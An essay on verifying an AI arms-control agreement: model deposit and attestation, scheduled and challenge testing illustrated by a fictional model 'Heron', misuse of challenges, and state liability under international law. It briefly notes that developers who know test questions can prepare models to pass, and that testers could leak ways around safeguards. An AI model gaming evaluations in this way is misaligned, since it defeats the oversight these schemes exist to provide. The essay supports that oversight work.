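Each of the main arms control methods has an equivalent for AI, but none transfers without changes.

| Arms control | Equivalent for AI models | Main change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a missile has moved, often within five days | Declaration of a new version or setting | The declaration comes before release |
| Routine inspection | Scheduled full test | Inspectors need deep access to one copy, not a visit to every copy |
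| Challenge inspection of a suspect site | Demand to test a suspect model | Inspectors test a copy that the developer deposited earlier |

Software changes much faster than weapons. A developer can move all its users to a new version within hours. If it had five days to report the change, people could be using an untested model for most of a week. A developer could also replace a suspect model with an older version long before challenge inspectors working to the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable got inside. Developers should therefore deposit an encrypted copy of every version when they register it, along with its system instructions, classifiers and tools. Inspectors could test that copy and use hashes and attestation to check that it matches what customers receive.

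Copying a model's weights also leaves no material trace, whereas a chemical plant may retain residues and stolen plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts. Baker and colleagues propose tracking the chips instead. States would declare their large data centres and what they use them for, and inspectors would check that the declared work explains all the computing. This could expose a large secret training project, but it would probably miss a small group running a stolen copy, because the method is designed for work that occupies thousands of chips for months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when used on a small scale.

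AI inspectors have an easier job than missile inspectors in one respect, because two copies of a model with the same hash are identical, while two missiles can carry different numbers of warheads. One test result can therefore cover 10,000 servers if they all use the same tools and settings, though a mistaken result would also apply to all of them.

New START's inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one. Testing a model thoroughly is more intrusive, because it may require fine-tuning or access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with such access could work out details of a model's design or leak ways around its safeguards. Physical visits are less sensitive. Harack and colleagues expect a visitor to a data centre to see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected.

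Some of the necessary technology was not ready when these proposals appeared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that it would take one to four years to develop a secure way to prove that the deployed model was the one tested. Harack and colleagues thought in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until the technology is ready, inspectors could work beside the developer's staff, but they would see more of the developer's secrets.

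### One model over a year

This subsection uses a fictional example with invented rules and numbers. A developer in Country A makes a model called Heron, and a joint inspectorate keeps the register of findings. Developers must report every change, and the inspectorate runs a short automatic test on each one before release. The inspectorate also runs two full tests a year, and any member state can request a challenge.

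The example uses the same capability scale as the earlier calculation of test intervals, with the threshold at 50. A full test takes two months and produces a best estimate and an upper estimate. Between full tests, the inspectorate keeps a running total:

running upper estimate = last upper estimate + 1 point a month + the most that each later change could have added

The monthly point allows for gradual improvements in tools and users' skill. The automatic tests supply the last figure. Heron's developer has built extra restrictions in advance and can switch them on within a day, so the rules do not set aside time for a response. A finding has one of three statuses:

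- **Valid:** the running upper estimate is below 50.
- **Suspended:** the running upper estimate has reached 50 or a full test is overdue, but no full or challenge test has produced a best estimate of 50 or more.
- **Withdrawn:** a full or challenge test has produced a best estimate of 50 or more, or a suspension has lasted 90 days.

| Date | Event | Running upper estimate | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
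| 1 January | The developer registers Heron, and the first full test begins | – | No finding yet |
| 1 March | The test gives a best estimate of 22 and an upper estimate of 30, as of 1 January | 32 | Valid |
| 1 April | An update to Heron's conversational style adds at most 2 points | 35 | Valid |
| 1 June | A link to scientific software adds at most 8 points | 45 | Valid |
| 1 July | The second full test begins | 46 | Valid |
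| 1 August | The developer asks to raise the limit on computation, which could add 4 points | 47, or 51 with the change | Valid, but the change has to wait |
| 1 September | The test gives a best estimate of 33 and an upper estimate of 38, as of 1 July, and the developer raises the limit | 44 | Valid |
| 1 October | An automatic test shows that a new scaffold could add 12 points | 57 | Suspended |
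| 1 November | A challenge test gives a best estimate of 52 | – | Withdrawn |

Until 1 March, the developer may offer Heron only to vetted customers. The changes in April and June pass the automatic test, so the developer can release them without a new full test. In August, the inspectorate cannot rule out that the higher limit would take Heron past the threshold, but the finding remains valid because users still have the old limit. A developer can always hold back its own changes in this way, so those changes need not lead to a suspension.

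The running total had allowed for an increase of 16 points between January and July, but in the second full test the best estimate was only 11 points higher. The inspectorate replaces the running total with the new result, which leaves enough room for the higher limit.

In late September, university researchers in another country report a scaffold that lets Heron do much more of a dangerous task. Country B files a challenge and attaches their report. The inspectorate runs its automatic test with the scaffold and suspends the finding on 1 October. It then spends a month testing the deposited copy and gets a best estimate of 52, with a range of 48 to 56. Heron might still be just below the threshold, but a no-uplift finding requires evidence that it is, so the inspectorate withdraws the finding.

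Results from the next scheduled test would not have arrived until 1 March, four months later. The scheduled test in July was also useful, because without it the running total would have reached 50 on 1 November even if nobody had built the scaffold and the developer had never raised the limit.

After the withdrawal, the developer could disconnect the scientific software and lower the limit on computation again. It would still need a new full test to restore the finding, because an automatic test measures only the change from a configuration that has already passed a full test. In the meantime, the developer could offer Heron under a safeguard finding. The inspectorate would also try the scaffold on every other registered model.

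The scheme is weakest where it relies on quick tests to show the most a change could add, because scores on those tests do not convert reliably into uplift. If the June update had really added 15 points instead of 8, the finding would have stayed valid for too long.

### What people can assume during a suspension

None of the proposals appears to specify what users and other states may assume while a finding is suspended. An agreement would have to do so, because during October the finding that Heron is below the threshold is suspended, but nobody has shown that Heron is above it.

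Most users could carry on as normal, since tasks such as translating letters do not depend on the finding. A company that has built a laboratory assistant on Heron should hear about the suspension the same day and stop citing the finding. The developer should hold back any change that might add capability, and let only vetted customers use the functions most relevant to weapons. The inspectorate should also suspend any finding that is based on a comparison with Heron.

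Other states should be free to stop relying on the finding immediately and to restrict Heron on their own territory, as Ethiopia and China did with the Boeing 737 MAX. They should not treat the suspension as evidence that Country A has broken its promise, because outsiders built the scaffold and Country A may have followed every rule. If every suspension counted as a breach, governments would have a reason to fight each one, and developers to keep quiet about new methods.

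Baker and colleagues list increasingly drastic steps for handling inconclusive evidence. Inspectors could ask for clarification, look more closely at the doubtful activity, or use methods that reveal more of the developer's secrets. In an extreme case, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during the investigation, which could be very expensive. Restricting one model would normally be enough in a case like Heron's. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that a state cannot get away with a series of small violations by keeping each one ambiguous. A milder measure would be to test a country's models more often if its findings were repeatedly suspended.

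The 90-day limit on suspensions matters because people may still be using the model during a suspension. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a suspension can only warn the people using it.

### How states could misuse challenges

Harack and colleagues warn that a state might demand an inspection for reasons unrelated to the agreement. For example, it might want to delay a rival's AI product. If every challenge automatically suspended a finding for 30 days, twelve well-timed challenges could keep it suspended for almost a year. In the Heron example, a challenge therefore has no effect on the finding until the inspectorate's own test supports the challenge.

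Frequent challenges would still cause false alarms. If the automatic test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, three challenges in a year have a 14% chance of causing at least one unjustified suspension. If ten rival states made three challenges each, the chance would be 79%.

An agreement could limit each state to three challenges a year, not counting any that turned out to be justified. It would be better to require new evidence for any further challenge to the same configuration than to limit how many challenges each model can face, because a friendly government could use up that allowance every January with weak challenges. New START's quota did not require countries to justify inspections, but the treaty covered only two countries, so neither could face demands from a group of rivals.

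The limits on each state's challenges should not be too strict. No state has used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, so an AI agreement may well end up with too few challenges. The inspectorate should be able to act on reports from researchers, companies and whistleblowers without waiting for a government to make an accusation, and those reports should not count towards any state's limit.

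A state could also use a challenge to steal secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test that secretly checks whether another country's model can recognise a certain camouflage pattern, which might reveal a military weakness. The tested state could ask to see the test first, but a developer that knows the questions can prepare its model to pass. Harack and colleagues suggest giving neutral states more access, or comparing tests that several parties have developed separately, but do not claim to have fully solved the problem.

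To reveal less about a model, Baker and colleagues would start with tests that report only whether it complies, and ask for more detail only if necessary. Yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot together, because 20 of them can distinguish between about a million possibilities (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). Limiting the number of challenges therefore also limits how much a rival can learn.

If automated tests can't settle a dispute, Harack and colleagues suggest bringing in human assessors at a secure neutral site. The assessors could examine sensitive material but report only whether it complied. Afterwards they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for governments or leading AI companies. In the most extreme version, they would live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most cases.

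A challenge to a commercial model could be much simpler. The accusing state would hand over its evidence, the inspectorate would run the tests, and the accuser would learn only whether the finding was valid, suspended or withdrawn. The inspectors would still be citizens of some country, so a state could try to recruit one as a spy. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions such as temporary accounts, records of everything testers do, and access only to what each tester needs.

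### Staff and time

The fictional example can also give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a full test takes ten people two months, an automatic test takes one person a week, and a challenge test takes six people a month. Heron had two full tests, four automatic tests and one challenge test:

(2 × 20) + (4 × 0.25) + 6 = 47 person-months

That is about four people working full time for a year. If the inspectorate covered 20 models and five of them faced a challenge, the combined scheme would need about 71 people, compared with 400 for running a full test on all 20 every month. But 71 is still about twice the 36 people in the EU AI Office's responsible unit when its powers began.

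Developers would need staff too. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testing takes up employees' time, particularly if the developer has to set up secure access. They recommend standard terms and a single person to coordinate each evaluation.

The harder problem is the length of a full test. Charnock and colleagues point out that even during 20 business days of testing, a model may change so much that the released version is no longer the one the testers examined. The deposited copy would prevent this only if the developer waited for the result. With a new model every six weeks, Heron's successor would be ready before the first two-month test ended.

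The inspectorate could apply Heron's finding to a successor if an automatic test showed that the successor was only slightly more capable. A much more capable successor would need its own full test, and the developer could offer it only to vetted customers until that test was finished. Developers would probably object most to this rule, because it would delay the wider release of the models they most wanted to sell.

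## Is a state responsible if a cleared model later proves dangerous?

Suppose Country A has signed a treaty that limits uplift from AI to 5 percentage points over tools without AI. On 1 January, its government clears a private company's closed model after competent tests measured its uplift at 2 points. On 1 April, researchers abroad publish a scaffold that raises its true uplift to 9 points, though nobody has measured this yet. On 1 June, a university sends the government a credible report of the problem. The government withdraws its clearance on 1 September, and the company takes the model off the market the same day. Country B complains that Country A has broken the treaty.

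A court would probably start with the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regard several of them as a statement of customary law, which binds all states. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act if its conduct, which includes failing to act, is attributable to it and breaches an obligation that was in force for it at the time. The articles set no general standard of fault, so whether Country A's good faith matters depends on the treaty.

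The condition about timing protects Country A from rules adopted later. If the parties cut the limit to 1 point in July, Country B can't use that change to challenge the January clearance, although the model would have to meet the new limit from July.

The same condition would be a serious obstacle to such a claim today, because no such treaty appears to be in force. Country B would have to rely on the older weapons conventions or on a general duty to prevent harm to other states. The extent of that duty is unsettled. The International Court of Justice's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), usually called the Bosnian Genocide judgment, expressly left open whether states have a general duty to stop others from violating international law.

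### When a company's acts count as the state's

A private company's conduct is not normally attributable to a state. The main exception is conduct that the state instructed, directed or controlled. In the 1980s the United States financed and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did. To hold it responsible for the contras' abuses, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In the Tadić case, an international criminal tribunal later accepted a looser test of "overall control", but on a different legal question. The International Law Commission left the required degree of control to be decided case by case.

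Licensing an AI company, or buying its products, would not meet either test. Owning the company would also not be enough, unless the company exercised public powers or the government used its ownership to bring about the release. If a ministry ordered a company to release a model despite a bad test result, the state would be responsible for the release itself.

The clearance is easier to attribute to the state than the release is. If a government institute issued the clearance, it is the state's own act, even if the official responsible ignored instructions. The same is probably true if the law authorises a private laboratory to issue findings, because the laboratory is then exercising governmental authority. Country A therefore could not escape responsibility for a careless test by pointing out that a contractor ran it.

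Country B is more likely to claim that Country A failed to regulate the company. According to the International Law Commission, claims about omissions are at least as common as claims about actions. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Albania was responsible for not warning other countries about mines that it knew, or must have known, were in its waters, whether or not it had laid them.

The court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change supports the same conclusion. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) reads it to mean that a state may commit a breach by regulating private actors inadequately. The state is still the main target of such claims because international law seldom binds companies directly. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that private developers have no duty under international human rights law to take precautions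 against an existential threat from AI.

### A duty to succeed or a duty to try

Some treaties require a state to achieve a result, while others require it to make a proper effort, which lawyers call due diligence. If the treaty requires Country A to ensure that no model on the market exceeds 5 points, its honest mistake is no defence. If the treaty requires it to take all reasonable measures to keep such models off the market, the January clearance is a defence until a careful government would have re-examined the model.

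In *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted a duty to "ensure" something as a duty of due diligence rather than a guarantee. The advisory opinion concerned private companies that explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national borders. Each company needs a state to sponsor it, and an international authority supervises the work. The sponsoring state must make its best possible efforts to get the company to comply, but it is not automatically liable when the company breaks the rules. Duties to "prevent" something usually work the same way.

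This is the closest existing parallel to an AI clearance, since a state vouches for a private operator under international supervision. It also suggests that negotiators who want a guarantee will have to state it explicitly. For example, they could write that a party is in breach whenever a model on its market exceeds the limit, regardless of what the party knew.

A guarantee would put the risk of new scaffolds on Country A, which profits from the model, and Country B would not have to prove what Country A's officials knew. But it would give Country A a reason not to look for problems, because any it found would be evidence of a breach. Few governments would accept liability for scaffolds that other people might publish later.

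A better solution is probably to combine due diligence with specific duties, such as retesting a model within 14 days of a credible report. If Country A missed that deadline, it would be in breach even if the model turned out to be harmless. The seabed rules contain similar "direct obligations", and a state that breaks one can't escape liability by showing that its supervision was otherwise reasonable.

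### How due diligence gets stricter

The ITLOS judges called due diligence "a variable concept". Measures that were once good enough may become inadequate as scientific or technical knowledge improves, and riskier activities require more care. A state therefore has to keep its rules under review, because they "may not be appropriate in perpetuity". It also has to act on plausible signs of danger when the science is still uncertain.

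In 2005 Uruguay authorised one of the world's largest pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). In the Pulp Mills case, the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a state must assess the environmental impact of such a project before it begins and monitor its effects continuously for as long as it operates. By analogy, a government that tested a model thoroughly once and then ignored it would not have been diligent.

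Argentina won only part of the case. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult before authorising the works, but not its duties to prevent pollution, and awarded no compensation. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, emphasises the link the court made between notifying other states and due diligence. ESIL's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* finds the court's statements on the exact relationship ambiguous, both here and in later disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. So without a specific duty to retest, Country B could not be sure that a missed test was a breach in itself.

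In the Bosnian Genocide judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state must act to prevent genocide as soon as it learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it, even if it isn't certain that the crime will happen. The case concerned Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, but found that Serbia had breached its duty to try to prevent them.

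A state's obligations depend partly on its influence over the people involved. Serbia's influence came from close political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs. Country A has more direct power because it can order the company to restrict the model.

The court also rejected the defence that nothing Serbia could have done would have worked, because several states acting together might have succeeded where one would have failed. A court could reject, for the same reason, an argument by Country A that rival models offered would-be attackers the same help anyway.

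Country B should not rely too heavily on this judgment, because the court limited its ruling to the Genocide Convention and noted that duties to prevent differ from treaty to treaty. A court might expect less of a state regulating useful software than of one whose allies are about to commit mass murder.

The climate opinion extends due diligence to an activity that millions of companies and people contribute to. CWR's *The ICJ Says Climate Action is a Legal Duty for All Countries* explains that the conduct of private actors within a state's jurisdiction or effective control is relevant to whether the state has met its obligations. The opinion was unanimous, but it is advisory and deals with the environment, so it would support an argument by Country B about AI but would not settle it.

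Courts may also expect less of a poor country than of a rich one. The climate opinion, for example, refers to states' "respective capabilities" in describing their duties under the Paris Agreement. A court could reasonably expect a government with a large AI institute to rerun a benchmark within days, while a government with no such staff might need outside help. The ITLOS judges warned that lower standards could create sponsoring states "of convenience", where companies would register to avoid strict rules. AI companies could do the same, so it would be safer for a treaty to give poorer countries technical help than to let them test less.

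### When a breach begins and ends

Article 14 of the International Law Commission's text contains three rules on when a breach occurs and how long it lasts. A completed act is a breach at the moment it happens, even if its effects last. A continuing act is a breach for as long as it goes on and the obligation remains in force. A state with a duty to prevent an event breaches that duty when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event continues in violation of the duty.

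The third rule is hard to apply to AI because the event could be either the availability of a model above the limit or an attack by someone who used the model. The table applies different treaty wordings to Country A.

| Duty in the treaty | When a breach would begin | Length by 1 September |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee that no model on the market exceeds 5 points | 1 April, when the scaffold takes the model to 9 points | 5 months |
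| Take all reasonable measures to keep such models off the market | 1 July, if a careful government would have acted within a month of the report | 2 months |
| Finish a new test within 14 days of a credible report | Mid-June | About 2½ months, if the test took until September |
| Take all reasonable measures to prevent attacks that use AI help | Only if an attack takes place | None in this example |

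The last row follows the Bosnian Genocide judgment. The court said that a state which wrongly does nothing is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide follows. The ITLOS judges, by contrast, noted that under customary law a state can be responsible for failing to meet its obligations even without material damage.

The two statements may be compatible, because a state can breach a duty to supervise a company without any accident, while a duty to prevent an event may be broken only if the event happens. But a court could read a loosely worded AI treaty as imposing either kind of duty. Negotiators should therefore define the duty in terms of the model's availability. Otherwise, Country B might have to wait for an attack before it had a claim.

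The position is different again for an open-weight model. The International Law Commission says that a breach of a duty to prevent the publication of certain information doesn't necessarily continue after publication, because publication may defeat the whole point of the duty. By the same reasoning, a state that wrongly allowed a company to publish dangerous weights might commit a single breach on the day of release, even though people could use the model for years. The continuing danger would still affect what the state owed other countries.

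### Country A's four dates

Country B's best argument about the January clearance is that Country A should have expected better scaffolds, so a clearance with no expiry date, safety margin or monitoring plan was inadequate from the start, even if the test result was correct. Country A would answer that it used the best methods available and left a margin of 3 points, and that a court should not judge it by what researchers invented later. Country A should win if it had a working plan for retesting. Country B's case would be much stronger if the January finding was already wrong when it was made because the testers were careless.

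Once the scaffold is published in April, Country A's responsibility depends on whether it owed a guarantee or only due diligence. Under a guarantee, Country B can argue that the model now exceeds the limit and that Country A's ignorance is irrelevant. Country A could plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes performance materially impossible. That defence would probably fail, because better scaffolds were foreseeable and Country A could still have restricted the model.

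Under a duty of due diligence, Country B would have to argue that Country A should already have known. The scaffold was public, and an automatic test might have exposed the problem within days. Country A would reply that researchers publish new tools constantly and that no government can test every one immediately. This is a good answer for the first few weeks, but it gets weaker if the scaffold became popular or if Country A had no system for tracking new tools.

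By June, Country A can no longer say it did not know of a serious risk, because the university's report is evidence of one. The government also has the power to restrict the model while it investigates. Country B does not have to show that officials were certain the report was right. In Country A's favour, outside reports are sometimes wrong, and officials need time to repeat the test.

Country A is therefore not in breach on the day the report arrives. If officials start a test within days and limit the riskiest functions in the meantime, they have a strong defence even if the final decision takes until September. If they leave the model fully available for three months and do nothing, Country B should win under almost any version of due diligence. It is uncertain how many days a careful government may take, which is a good reason to write a deadline into the treaty.

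Country B can still complain about the months before the model was withdrawn in September, because a state does not cancel a past breach by stopping. Country A's best reply is that the withdrawal shows its system working, and that a decision based on better evidence does not prove that its earlier decisions were unreasonable. The withdrawal would not help Country A much if internal records showed that officials had confirmed the danger in July and waited for the company to launch a replacement.

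### Relying on an international inspector

Country A's defence is stronger if a joint inspectorate, rather than its own institute, approved the model in January. The approval would show that independent experts had found the evidence good enough, and Country A could reasonably rely on it at first. The approval would be weaker evidence if the company had withheld information that Country A could have obtained.

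Country A could not rely on the approval indefinitely. Under the Bosnian Genocide judgment, a state that asks United Nations bodies to act must still do what it can itself. By analogy, if the university's report reached Country A first, the government could not simply forward it and wait. Other governments that relied on the approval might also have to act within their own territory once they knew of the report.

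The international inspectorate that cleared the model may itself have made the mistake. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility don't cover the responsibility of international organisations, so a treaty would need its own rule on who pays for a negligent test. Under the seabed mining rules, the company and the international authority are each liable for their own wrongful acts, and the sponsoring state is liable for its own failures. An AI treaty could divide responsibility in the same way.

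The articles also let states replace the general rule with a different one by treaty. For example, a treaty could treat a valid finding from the inspectorate as proof of compliance, provided the state had disclosed everything it knew. That protection should end as soon as the inspectorate suspends or withdraws the finding. Such a rule would encourage states to submit their models, but anyone harmed while the protection applied might have no claim against the state.

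### Stopping, warning and repairing

A state must stop a continuing breach without waiting for a court order. For Country A, that could mean restricting the model's weapons-related functions, disconnecting it from the scaffold or taking it off the market. It should also warn other governments, whose companies may be using the same model. The Corfu Channel and Pulp Mills cases support a duty to warn or notify, but neither was about software, so a treaty should state the duty and set a deadline.

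The responsible state must then make full reparation, which means restoring, as far as possible, the situation that would have existed without the breach. It may restore what was lost, pay compensation or give satisfaction, such as an apology or acceptance of a court's declaration. Country A can withdraw a closed model, but users will keep what they have already learned from it. This does not extend the breach beyond 1 September, though it may increase the reparation Country A owes.

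Compensation requires proof that the state's failure caused the damage. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the International Court of Justice declared that Serbia had broken its duty, and did not accept the argument that nothing would have worked as a defence. But it awarded Bosnia no money, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had acted.

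Uplift figures show how hard that proof would be. Suppose an attacker who used Country A's model in August succeeded. A person like this has a 4% chance of success with tools that don't use AI and a 13% chance with the model and the scaffold. If the attacker would have tried either way, the chance that the attack succeeded because of AI is

(13 − 4) ÷ 13 ≈ 69%

But Country A's failure was leaving this model on the market after June. If the attacker would have switched to a rival model that gave a 10% chance of success, the chance that an earlier withdrawal would have prevented the attack is only

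(13 − 10) ÷ 13 ≈ 23%

The court has not set a percentage, but 23% seems unlikely to be enough. If several countries had each left a similar model available, each could make the same argument, and the victims might get nothing from any of them. The ITLOS judges also required proof of a causal link and refused to presume one. A treaty could reverse the burden of proof or make states share the cost.

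Victims may also go uncompensated if the company is bankrupt and Country A has not broken its duty, because Country A would then owe nothing. The judges in the seabed case suggested a trust fund to cover such damage. They also noted that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability, which does not depend on fault, with a limit on the amount payable. Either approach could work for AI. For example, developers could pay into a fund according to their revenue, so that victims would not have to prove that a government had been careless.

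Country B may not need to be a victim to complain. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports that states owe the duties in the climate opinion to the international community as a whole, and the commission's articles let any party invoke a duty that protects a group's collective interest. A treaty against AI help for weapon-makers would probably create such a duty. But Country B would still need a court with jurisdiction. Bosnia could sue Serbia only because the Genocide Convention gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes under the convention, and the court could not rule on Serbia's other obligations. Unless the AI treaty contained a similar clause, or Country A had otherwise accepted the court's jurisdiction, Country B would have to rely on diplomacy.
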